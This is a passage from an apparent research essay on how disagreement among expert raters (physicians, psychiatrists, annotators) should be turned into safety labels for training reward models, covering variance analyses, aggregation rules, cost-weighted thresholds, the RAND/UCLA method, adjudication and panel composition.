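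HealthBench has a much larger panel than the psychiatrist study. In each case, physicians judge whether a model's response to a medical conversation meets one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases and 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Physician identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual, which Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as physicians' reactions to particular cases plus random inconsistency.

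That interpretation overstates the disagreement. Their model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes differences between responses that both physicians recognised, such as when one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it. The split rate allows a rough correction. With labels of 0 and 1, the squared difference between two verdicts is 1 if they split and 0 otherwise, so its average is the split rate, 0.225. The variance from disagreement is half that, about 0.1125, or 62% of the total label variance of 0.1807. Subtracting the variance due to differences in physicians' general leniency leaves about 60%.

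| Source | Share of label variance |
|---|---|
| The physician's general leniency | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Other differences between cases that physicians agree on | About 22% |
| Physicians' differing reactions to a case, plus slips | About 60% |

The 60% could be mostly slips or mostly stable disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, so most splits are one against one. Using the formula for repeat ratings, with agreement between physicians at 77.5%, gives very different answers depending on how consistent each physician is:

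| How often a physician would repeat their own verdict | How often two physicians' settled verdicts agree |
|---|---|
| 77.5% | 100% |
| 85% | 89% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 100% | 77.5% |

Every split in the top row is a slip, and none in the bottom row is. Adding a third physician would show which verdict is more common, but not whether any of the three would repeat their own. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians' inconsistency with their own verdicts might make up 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding in breast biopsies, only 53% of the time. The estimate is only a guess, because pathologists reading tissue slides may be more or less consistent than physicians reading chatbot replies.

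Mixture models would also work poorly on these data. If the physicians' shared cases were spread evenly, each pair would have only about two cases in common.

### Missing information and medical ambiguity

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict a split. The physician's apparent specialty made no detectable difference, and removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual pass rates lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A model that used the full text of each case predicted splits no better than chance.

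Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 cases, physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the conversation through a separate group process. The split rate was 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 28.0% when there was uncertainty that better information could remove, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing. This kind of uncertainty multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55. When the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, the split rate was 13.4% and the odds barely changed.

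This is good evidence that incomplete conversations are harder to judge consistently. Two physicians who have to guess a patient's age or medication may guess differently, even if they would give the same advice to the same patient. Still, the categories explained only about 3.4% of the variation in splits. The comparison also has no reported adjustment for the criterion the physicians were applying, and nobody supplied the missing details to see whether the physicians then agreed.

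The result for medical ambiguity provides little evidence about differences of principle. Two psychiatrists can disagree about whether a chatbot should talk to someone in crisis even if they agree on all the evidence. Unsettled evidence also need not cause disagreement, since two physicians who know that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled can agree that a good response should admit it.

### Why did the raters matter so much more in the psychiatrist study?

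Physicians' general leniency explains little of the variation in HealthBench, but one of Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists scored boundaries 1.69 points lower on average than another did, on a five-point scale. Part of this contrast arises because raters who are strict on some criteria and lenient on others can look alike when their scores are averaged over all criteria. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in pass rates. The three psychiatrists' averages across all eight criteria have a standard deviation of 0.29 points, or about 7% of the distance from 1 to 5, which is nearly the same as in HealthBench. For boundaries alone, the figure is 23%.

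HealthBench shows signs of this as well. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applies each criterion, it accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion alone. That suggests the new term's share is about 8%, more than three times the share for general leniency.

The number of raters also affects how precise these estimates are. If the three psychiatrists were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation among psychiatrists in general would run from about half the observed value to six times it. They weren't, and their deliberately varied backgrounds probably increased the differences between them. The HealthBench estimate is much more precise because it comes from 186 physicians. But if a developer uses three particular experts to label its data, the differences between those three affect the labels even if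 those differences aren't typical of experts in general.

The form of the question probably also matters. HealthBench physicians gave a yes or no on one criterion, while the psychiatrists rated a whole response on a broad scale whose descriptions combined several requirements. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on whether a response contains an AI disclaimer, but not on whether it needs one. A narrow criterion leaves that question of principle to whoever writes the criteria, so a dataset can have high agreement because they settled the question before the ratings began.

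A five-point scale doesn't always produce poor agreement, however. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a medical evaluation in which clinicians using rating scales reached an ICC of 0.43. They contrast this with their own 2.4%, which isn't comparable because it is the share of variance due to physicians' leniency, not a measure of agreement. A fairer comparison is HealthBench's chance-corrected agreement, which is slightly lower at about 0.36.

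Separating these explanations would require the same experts to rate the same responses in both formats. Bologna and colleagues came close by having their physicians rate both whole answers and individual sentences. They also reported agreement after reducing the sentence ratings to one yes/no result per answer.

| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentences, three-point scale | Sentences, combined into yes or no |
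|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Rating sentences separately seemed to improve agreement on correctness but reduce it on relevance, which depends on the whole answer. The gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks, because the physicians' sentence ratings gave average correctness scores of 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1, and this coefficient, like raw agreement, is high when nearly everything passes. Agreement on risks stayed low in both formats. Bologna and colleagues suggest that this is because raters have to judge what an answer should have included but didn't. Many safety failures are omissions of this kind, so dividing responses into sentences may not help much with them.

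### Annotator Policy Models

Oesterling and colleagues developed Annotator Policy Models to infer each rater's working rules from that rater's existing labels. They describe every text by factual features, such as whether it mentions a weapon or whether the AI changes the subject. For each rater, they then fit a small model that predicts "unsafe" only if certain features, or combinations of them, are present. Because all the raters' models use the same features, researchers can compare the rules directly, even when the raters have labeled few of the same texts.

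In a controlled test, the researchers told one language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference. On two safety datasets, the fitted models matched the labels of five language-model annotators 71% to 83% of the time. They were worse at finding unsafe texts, and on one dataset the rule-based version caught only 48% to 62% of those the annotators had labelled unsafe.

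The researchers then applied the method to DICES, in which 123 people each rated 350 chatbot conversations. Some raters had misunderstood the instructions and marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these objections to ambiguity in the policy, but they could equally reflect a principle, such as the belief that a chatbot should challenge harmful claims. The researchers acknowledge that their method shows which annotators disagree and about what, but not why.

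The method would need changes for a clinical panel because it only uses features that are present in a text, on the assumption that safe content doesn't need to be listed. It wouldn't capture the objection of a psychiatrist who marks down every reply without an AI disclaimer. A team could add "gives no disclaimer" as a feature, but it would have to anticipate which omissions matter to its experts.

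Experts can also explain their ratings, although Oesterling and colleagues warn that these explanations are expensive and may be rationalisations. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items according to whether one sentence follows from another, and gave reasons for their labels. They then judged whether their own and each other's reasons were valid. Fewer items kept several labels after the annotators checked their own work, and fewer still after they checked one another's. A label is probably an error if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, but one that only colleagues reject may be an error or a minority view. A panel whose members hold different principles should therefore give more weight to annotators' checks of their own labels.

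### Written policy or personal judgment?

Teams can prevent some of this confusion by deciding beforehand whether raters should apply a written policy or give their own judgment. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. To test the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

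| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition did not reduce disagreement, so telling raters to apply a standard isn't enough if the standard leaves the hard cases open. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. But people can apply a policy they dislike, so high agreement shows that the policy is clear and that raters follow it, not that they think it is right. It is also uncertain whether clinicians would set aside their professional judgment about suicide as readily as these raters set aside their opinions about tweets.

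If experts are applying a policy, disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that the policy has a gap, and the team can correct either. If they are giving their own judgment, disagreement may be the information the team wanted, although it could still be a mistake. The psychiatrists received shared instructions and a detailed rubric, but each used a personal standard where these left gaps. Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing the two approaches like this, because the resulting labels neither follow one policy consistently nor show clearly what the experts think.

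For teams that choose a written policy, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item. If two experts cite different guidelines for the same response, the policy probably needs a rule for which takes priority. If they cite the same guideline but reach opposite verdicts, its wording may be unclear or one of them may have made a mistake, and having them rate the response again could help to tell which. If an expert can't find a guideline that fits, the policy doesn't cover the case, and its writers need to decide it themselves.

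## Which label should a divided panel produce?

Every response in a reward model's training data needs a target label, even if the experts still disagree about it after the team has corrected mistakes and rewritten unclear instructions. Several rules can turn split verdicts into a label, and they often give opposite labels for the same verdicts. Which rule is sensible depends on what the experts disagree about and how much harm each kind of wrong label would do.

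### Eight ways to handle a split

The most familiar rule, a majority vote, gives a hard label and discards the minority's verdict, so a two-to-one split produces the same label as a unanimous panel. Averaging the ratings lets the minority's ratings affect the label. With pass/fail verdicts, the mean equals the vote share, which can serve directly as a soft label. On a five-point scale the two can differ, as they did for response 4 in the invented example.

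A latent-class model also gives a soft label, but it weights the experts by their estimated accuracy. The strictest rule labels a response unsafe if any expert objects.

The other three options need more than the ratings. In adjudication, the experts discuss the response until they agree, or another expert decides. A team can also leave the response out of the training data, or send it for review so that someone can collect more ratings or change the policy before the response gets a label.

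The table shows the target that each rule needing only ratings gives for two splits from the latent-class example, in which expert A rarely flags a safe response and B and C often do. Each value is the target probability that the response is unsafe. In the cross-entropy formula, t is the probability that the response is safe, so it equals 1 minus the value shown.

| Rule | Only A flags | B and C flag |
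|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 |
| Mean or vote share | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Latent-class probability | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Unsafe if any expert objects | 1 | 1 |

If the error rates in that example are right and 300 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, the rules make these mistakes:

| Rule | Unsafe responses labelled safe | Safe responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-class probability above 0.5 | 90 | 14 |
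| Majority vote | 65 | 69 |
| Unsafe if any expert objects | 8 | 364 |

The any-objection rule catches nearly every unsafe response, but it rejects more than half of the safe ones. It also becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each expert independently objects to 5% of safe responses, a panel of three will reject 14% of them and a panel of ten will reject 40%. A team that adds experts to improve its labels could therefore make its model more cautious without intending to.

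In this example, leaving out the split responses would remove 552 of the 1,000 responses, including 189 of the 300 unsafe ones. Of the 111 unsafe responses that remained, all three experts caught 103, and the other eight would be labeled "safe". The reward model would learn mostly from obvious cases but would still have to score subtle ones after training. Discarding the most contested of Jafari and colleagues' responses would especially reduce the data on suicide and self-harm.

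### Weighing misses against false alarms

To turn a probability into a hard label, a team has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Let q be the probability that a response is unsafe, M the cost of a miss (labelling an unsafe response safe) and F the cost of a false alarm (labelling a safe response unsafe). Then:

expected cost of the label "safe" = qM

expected cost of the label "unsafe" = (1 − q)F

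"Unsafe" is the cheaper label when (1 − q)F is less than qM, which rearranges to

q > F / (F + M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. F and M then stand for how much worse each error is than the correct decision about the same response.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The response that only A flagged is labeled unsafe, because its probability of being unsafe is 0.73, and the one that B and C flagged is labeled safe, because its probability is 0.42. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1 and both are labeled unsafe. A lone flag from B or C is also enough, since it implies a probability of 0.12. With this weighting, the rule produces the same labels as the any-objection rule.

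The any-objection rule is therefore reasonable for this panel if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 9, the rule's errors total about 440 per 1,000 responses, compared with about 650 for a majority vote. If both errors count as 1, the rule's total is 372 and the majority vote's is 134.

The best cut-off depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, so choosing any cut-off implies a value for that ratio. A team that labels responses unsafe above 0.4 is treating a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone has discussed it.

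### Refusing too much is also a cost

A false alarm can hurt users, even though it errs on the side of caution. Jafari and colleagues point out that a generic disclaimer and a refusal to engage can feel invalidating to a distressed user. In a crisis, a refusal may also leave the person without the resources they need, or make their symptoms worse. Jafari and colleagues also argue that ending a supportive conversation too readily may do the most harm to people with little access to professional care, while people in acute crisis may suffer most when a chatbot fails to direct them to help.

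Elkan warns that people often get costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. A safety team can avoid this by comparing every outcome with the user receiving no reply at all. Suppose that a safe reply does the user an amount of good b, an unsafe reply does an amount of harm H, and a refusal does an amount of harm r. Refusing when the reply was safe costs b + r, because the user loses the benefit and suffers the refusal. Sending an unsafe reply costs H − r more than refusing would have. The threshold is therefore

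q > (b + r) / (b + H)

With b = 1, H = 9 and a harmless refusal, this gives a threshold of 0.1, as before. If a refusal does 2 units of harm, the threshold rises to 0.3. A response flagged by both B and C would still be labeled unsafe, but a response flagged only by B or only by C would not.

A wrong label can do more harm for some responses than for others. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments, where the loss from approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. Similarly, a team could use a lower threshold for a reply about stopping medication than for one about exam nerves.

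The probability also has to reflect how common unsafe responses are where the team will use the model. The values of 0.73 and 0.42 assume that 30% of responses are unsafe, which might be true of a dataset that a team filled with difficult conversations. If only 5% of responses in ordinary use are unsafe, the same verdicts give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.08. Elkan provides the formula for this correction, which assumes that the two settings differ only in the proportion of unsafe responses, not in the kinds of safe and unsafe responses they contain. With a threshold of 0.1, the correction changes the label for B and C's joint flag from "unsafe" to "safe".

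Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, to the trained model's probabilities. Part of the argument is that changing the mix of training examples has little effect on decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, which may not be true of neural reward models. But keeping probabilities in the labels also lets a team change its mind about the costs without labelling anything again.

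This works well for a filter, which has a threshold. Reinforcement learning has none, so the reward itself has to reflect how harmful an unsafe response is. If a team used the formula r = h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is the probability that the response is safe, an unsafe response would count as 0, the same as a safe but useless one. A response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a 10% chance of being unsafe would earn 0.81, while a certainly safe response with a helpfulness of 0.5 would earn only 0.5. If an unsafe response counts as −9 instead of 0, the riskier response has an expected value of 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.09, and the safe one scores higher.

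### What a soft label does to the score

A soft label gives the reward model a definite score to aim for, while a hard label only gives it a direction. In the cross-entropy loss, the slope with respect to the raw score r is

σ(r) − t

The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when σ(r) = t, or

r = log(t / (1 − t))

This quantity is the log-odds of the label. It is 0 for a label of 0.5, positive for labels closer to "safe" and negative for labels closer to "unsafe".

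If t = 1, the slope is always negative, so a higher score always reduces the loss and no finite score is best. For example, raising the score from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. The table shows the score that best fits each label.

| Rule | Only A flags | B and C flag |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | As high as possible | As low as possible |
| Vote share | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Latent-class probability | −1.0 | 0.3 |

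In practice, scores stay finite because training stops, developers penalise extreme values, and similar responses may have different labels. But a majority vote still pushes the score for a response that split the panel two to one as hard as the score for a unanimous one.

A soft label also keeps the loss above zero. For t = 0.67, the loss can't fall below about 0.64 even if the model reproduces the label exactly. A team that compares losses between datasets could mistake a higher loss for a poor fit when it only reflects a larger share of split labels.

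Using the vote share is equivalent to not combining the verdicts at all. If a team trains on each expert's verdict as a separate hard label, the average of the three losses for a two-to-one split is

−[(2/3) log p + (1/3) log(1 − p)]

which is the loss for a soft label of 2/3. A team can therefore keep the individual verdicts, along with a record of who gave each one, and still train the same model. The only difference is that responses with more raters would get more weight, unless the team corrects for it.

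When all three members of a small panel agree, the vote share gives a label of exactly 0 or 1, and the score again has no limit. Laplace smoothing, which Elkan discusses for probabilities from decision trees, adds one imaginary vote to each side. Three "safe" verdicts out of three then give a label of 4/5 instead of 1, with a best score of about 1.4, while 30 out of 30 give 0.97. The smaller panel gets a less extreme label, which is appropriate because three matching verdicts are weak evidence.

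The same mathematics applies to pairs of responses. If two of three experts prefer the first response, the soft Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the first response scores 0.7 more than the second. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

### A probability of harm or a share of opinion?

A soft label of 0.67 can mean two different things. If experts disagree about whether a dose in a response is toxic, there is a right answer, and 0.67 expresses how confident the team should be. Better evidence, such as a pharmacology reference, would move the label towards 0 or 1. But if 67% of psychiatrists think a chatbot should keep talking to a user who mentions self-harm, the label measures how opinion is divided among psychiatrists. Asking another thousand of them would make the estimate more precise without moving it towards 0 or 1.

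The cost rule requires a probability like the one for the toxic dose. A team that instead enters the share of experts who hold a view assumes that each expert is equally likely to be correct. The team may decide that this is a fair way to treat a moral disagreement, but it can't derive the assumption from the ratings. A latent-class probability doesn't measure the share of experts who hold a view, because the model can count a consistent minority's ratings as errors.

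Experts can also give opposite verdicts when they agree about the facts. Suppose three experts all think a reply has a 30% chance of doing harm. An expert who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm will flag it, and one who considers them equally bad will pass it. Since they agree on the probability, the result of their vote depends on how they weigh the two errors.

One remedy would be to ask experts how likely and how serious the harm is, and let the developer set the threshold openly. Jafari and colleagues asked for likelihood and severity separately, but the scores had a correlation of 0.914. The psychiatrists may have formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both, or the more serious dangers in these responses may have been the more likely ones. Either way, asking about likelihood and severity separately may not produce independent scores.

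### An established rule from medicine

Medicine has a procedure for turning divided expert ratings into decisions. Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method in the mid-1980s to find out how often doctors performed operations that patients didn't need, and later extended it to operations that patients needed but didn't get. The method relies on expert judgment where trial evidence is missing, because clinical trials rarely cover every combination of symptoms and test results.

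A panel, usually of nine experts, rates a procedure from 1 to 9 for each of hundreds of specific patient descriptions. A 1 means the harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. The experts first rate every case alone, after reading a review of the evidence and a list of definitions. They then meet for a day or two. Each expert sees how the ratings were distributed and where their own rating fell, and a moderator leads a discussion of the cases on which they differed. Afterward, each expert rates every case again, alone. Nobody presses the panel to agree, because the purpose of the meeting is to separate real clinical disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding.

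The method then classifies each case by the median and spread of the final ratings. The last column below shows how a safety team could adapt the method.

| Final ratings | Medical classification | Possible safety label |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 7 to 9, without disagreement | Appropriate | Safe |
| Median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement | Uncertain | Soft label or review |
| Median of 1 to 3, without disagreement | Inappropriate | Unsafe |

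For a panel of nine, "disagreement" traditionally means that at least three experts rate the case from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. Suppose the ratings are 1, 1, 2, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 8, but the case counts as uncertain because three experts rated it from 1 to 3. If the expert who gave the 2 had given a 4, the case would have counted as appropriate.

A newer definition works for panels of any size. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and finds disagreement if that distance exceeds

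2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint between the two percentiles)

In the example, the percentiles are 4 and 8, so the distance between them is 4. Their midpoint is 6, which is 1 away from 5, so the limit is 3.85. The distance exceeds this limit, so the panel also disagrees under the newer definition.

This rule is better than a plain average for safety labels because a group of strong objectors affects the label even when the median is high. But "uncertain" covers both a panel that unanimously gives a 5 and a panel split between 1s and 9s. A safety team should record which it was, since a mildly worrying response and a sharply disputed one need different treatment. The method also needs a larger panel than most safety projects have. Its developers recommend at least seven experts, and on a panel of three, a single person at either end of the scale would make up a third of the panel.

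There is some evidence that the method works. A panel rated an operation to clear the main artery in the neck in 1984, when researchers had completed only one randomised trial of it. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 types of case, covering about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and contradicted none. The trials didn't test the remaining ratings. Researchers also convened three separate panels for each of two procedures. The panels on restoring blood flow to the heart reached similar conclusions, but agreement among the hysterectomy panels was less than adequate. The evidence on hysterectomy was weaker, which suggests that the method is least reliable where experts have the least evidence. Judgments about how a chatbot should talk to someone in distress are probably closer to the hysterectomy case.

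### Should experts talk until they agree?

Adjudication goes further than the RAND/UCLA method because it requires a single final answer. The best case for it comes from *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs of patients' eyes for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. Each first graded the photographs alone. They then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed.

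The individual specialists had each caught only 74% to 82% of the cases that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their original grades caught 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion. In a majority vote on safety labels, two experts can likewise outvote a third who has noticed a real problem.

The comparison is somewhat circular, because the specialists were judging their earlier grades by their own later ones, and Krause and colleagues didn't check the consensus against an independent test. But the reasons for many of the changes are reassuring, because one doctor can point them out to another in the photograph. A specialist reviewed 193 disagreements between the consensus and the majority vote of three other eye doctors, and found that the doctors had overlooked tiny bulges in blood vessels in 36% of them. Marks such as dust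 on the lens had caused another 20%.

Through discussion, the specialists also found that the official grades were ambiguous in some cases, and they resolved many of their disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. Some had been looking for swelling near the centre of the retina in a wider zone than the protocol specified. Discussion could also help a safety panel if one expert has noticed a dangerous drug interaction or misread the scale.

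Adjudication is slow, but a team can reserve it for the data used to tune and test the model. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated grades for the 3,737 images that guided their choice of model settings and the 1,958 images in the final test. They used ordinary grades for the more than 1.6 million training images.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists, for three reasons. The psychiatrists had already calibrated their ratings together, and more discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgment. Their disagreements came from different clinical frameworks, so someone would have had to abandon theirs to reach a consensus. And adjudicating means assuming there is a correct answer, but one psychiatrist remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response."

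The study had no adjudication round, so none of this has been tested. The argument about calibration is the weakest, because practising on a few examples before rating is different from discussing the responses that later divide a panel. The retina specialists discovered the gaps in their definitions only by arguing over real images. The psychiatrists' scale for boundaries also had a gap, which they would probably have found by discussing a few of the replies it didn't cover.

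The argument about frameworks is much stronger. Closing the gap would not have settled whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI. Forcing an answer would have produced a clean label but concealed a real dispute. A ruling by a senior clinician would have had the same effect, and the reward model would then have learned that clinician's framework on the responses where frameworks matter most.

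One compromise, based on the RAND/UCLA procedure, is to have experts discuss a split and then rate the response again in private, while remaining free to disagree. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996) studied a panel of heart specialists and surgeons in the Netherlands who rated 1,126 types of case in two rounds, and found that agreement was higher in the second round. More agreement doesn't prove better judgment, because people may defer to a confident colleague. A safety team could ask anyone who changes a rating to say why. A reason such as "I missed the second medication" supports the new rating, while "the others seemed sure" does not.

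### Proposals for keeping the disagreement

Jafari and colleagues make four proposals for handling disagreement without forcing a consensus.

They suggest choosing the rule separately for each criterion. Developers would calculate how reliable the ratings are on each one, combine them in the usual way where reliability is adequate, and use other methods where it isn't. Separating the criteria is a good idea, but reliability is a poor guide to which rule each one needs. In their own data, ratings of correctness were no more reliable than ratings of empathy, although correctness is much more a question of fact, and no criterion had adequate reliability. It would make more sense to start from the kind of question each criterion involves. Experts can adjudicate whether a dose is correct, but whether a reply should include a disclaimer is a policy question, however closely a particular panel agrees.

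Their second proposal is to have experts declare their clinical framework before they start rating, so that each rating can be linked to a framework. An advance declaration is more convincing than an explanation given in an interview afterwards, because the team can check whether it predicts the ratings. It may not predict them well, since the frameworks that the psychiatrists described in interviews fit their harm scores poorly. A team would also need several experts for each framework to distinguish its effect from one person's habits.

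Jafari and colleagues also want developers to escalate responses that divide experts, either by making the system behave more cautiously or by having a human review them. This resembles the "uncertain" category in the RAND/UCLA method and is probably the most useful of the four proposals for labelling, because it prevents a contested response from being given a confident label. The proposal is harder to apply once a chatbot is in use, since no panel has rated the new reply. The system would have to predict where experts would disagree, and a model given the full text of HealthBench cases failed to do this.

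Choosing the more cautious behaviour also favours one side of a divided panel. If experts disagree over whether a chatbot should keep talking to a distressed user, ending the conversation sides with those who wanted it to stop. Jafari and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of over-escalation can hurt people who have nowhere else to get help. Human review avoids the problem only if the reviewers have the time and authority to decide each case on its merits.

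Finally, they propose giving more weight to experts whose framework fits the setting. A crisis hotline, for example, might favour clinicians who share its approach. The label can depend heavily on these weights. In the invented example, experts A, B and C rated response 4 as 1, 5 and 3. With equal weights, the average is 3 and the rescaled label is 0.5. The label is 0.375 if A has half the total weight and the others a quarter each, and 0.625 if B has half instead. For a general-purpose chatbot, nobody knows in advance whether the next user is in crisis or curious about coping strategies. Jafari and colleagues accept that choosing a framework during a conversation is an unsolved problem.

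### Who chooses the panel?

Anyone who chooses the experts has already weighted their views, since an expert who isn't on the panel has a weight of zero. If 60% of a profession would pass a response and 40% would flag it, a randomly chosen panel of three will flag it by majority vote 35% of the time, and a panel of nine will still flag it 27% of the time. A developer that picks the experts itself can determine the result, even if it counts the votes fairly.

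On medical panels, doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it as appropriate more often than other specialists do, and primary care doctors rate it as appropriate least often. Panels drawn from one discipline also tend to approve of more uses than mixed panels do. *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared how a panel of chiropractors and a mixed panel of chiropractors and medical doctors rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) examined whether panel membership might explain why a mixed panel's conclusions about aneurysm surgery differed from the recommendations of specialist societies.

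None of these groups is necessarily more biased than the others. Surgeons may know best how well an operation works, and primary care doctors may see more of the patients who do badly afterwards. Psychiatrists who work in emergency departments and those who treat patients for years could differ in the same way. A mixed panel makes these differences visible, but someone still has to decide how many seats each group gets.

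*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* is a systematic review of panels that decide which patients have a disease. It found that the vast majority of panels had three or fewer members, which it considers low for cases that are hard by definition. It recommends an odd number of members when the panel votes, members from every relevant field, and, where possible, the same members for every patient. It also recommends reporting each member's expertise and years of experience.

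A safety team would need to report more than its experts' qualifications. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study were all qualified, but nobody could have learned from their job titles that one of them expected an AI disclaimer in every reply. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers disclose which expert perspectives shaped a system and acknowledge that others exist. They also note that patients, carers, peer supporters and community health workers may have different ideas of good care, based on their own experience. Adding these people would probably split the panel more often. It would also give a say to those who live with the harm from over-refusal and missed danger, which the labelling threshold is supposed to reflect.

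## How does the choice of label change the trained model?

Experiments that use different rules to turn the same ratings into training labels have found effects ranging from large to undetectable. In one study, language models became much less toxic when researchers averaged the ratings or kept them all than when they took a majority vote. In another, soft labels made a hate-speech classifier less confident but no more accurate. Most of the raters in these experiments were not experts, so the results are only indirect evidence about expert panels.

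### Five rules for the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to prompts about gender. Each participant rated five responses on a five-point scale, and each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters. They turned the toxicity ratings into training data under five rules and trained seven language models on each version. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1.

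| Rule | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a whole score | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | About 260 | −0.039 |

The paper doesn't report the amount of training data for each rule, so the middle column is an estimate based on the paper's totals and its finding that raters differed, at least slightly, on 85.3% of responses.

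Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did, and they conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. Their averaging result counts against this explanation. An average hides disagreement about a response just as a majority vote does, yet it achieved 95% of the reduction. The two most successful rules share a simpler feature, that every rating affects the labels.

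A majority vote wastes many ratings on a five-point scale. If three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, no score has a majority, so the rule picks one of the three at random. It also picks at random when a response has only two raters and they differ. In these cases a majority vote is no better than asking one person, which may be why the two rules had such similar results. A safety panel of three people giving pass/fail verdicts can't tie, so a majority vote might do less damage there.

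The result for unanimous responses mostly reflects the small size of the dataset. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. If both must have unanimous ratings, and unanimity on one is independent of unanimity on the other, only about 2% of the possible pairs would remain. A fair test would compare the unanimous responses with a random sample of the same size.

The comparison between averaging and majority vote is the fairest in the study, because both rules give one label to each of the same responses. The number of training pairs may still differ, since two responses with equal scores presumably can't form a pair. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority vote did. The paper shows confidence intervals only in a chart, and its text includes no p-value for this difference. The p-values for other comparisons imply standard errors between about 0.018 and 0.037. A standard error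 of 0.018 would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.036 to 0.106, and one of 0.037 would give an interval from about zero to 0.143. The advantage of averaging is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also appear to have trained each model only once under each rule, so some of the difference could be due to chance variation in training.

Two human experts checked 50 of the responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. But a lower toxicity score doesn't show that a model learned its raters' views, because a model that gave bland answers to everything would also score low.

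Averaging might help less with an expert panel. Each participant rated only five responses, so one person's strictness affected few labels and acted much like random error. Three experts who rate everything bring the same habits and principles to every label.

The researchers also tested how much detail a label needs. They trained models on the original five-point ratings, on the ratings merged into three categories, and on two categories with the neutral ratings dropped. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five categories, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The difference between five categories and two was statistically significant (p = 0.014), although the two-category version also had less data. Converting detailed ratings to pass/fail before training may therefore lose useful information, even if everyone's ratings are counted.

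### Soft labels change confidence more than answers

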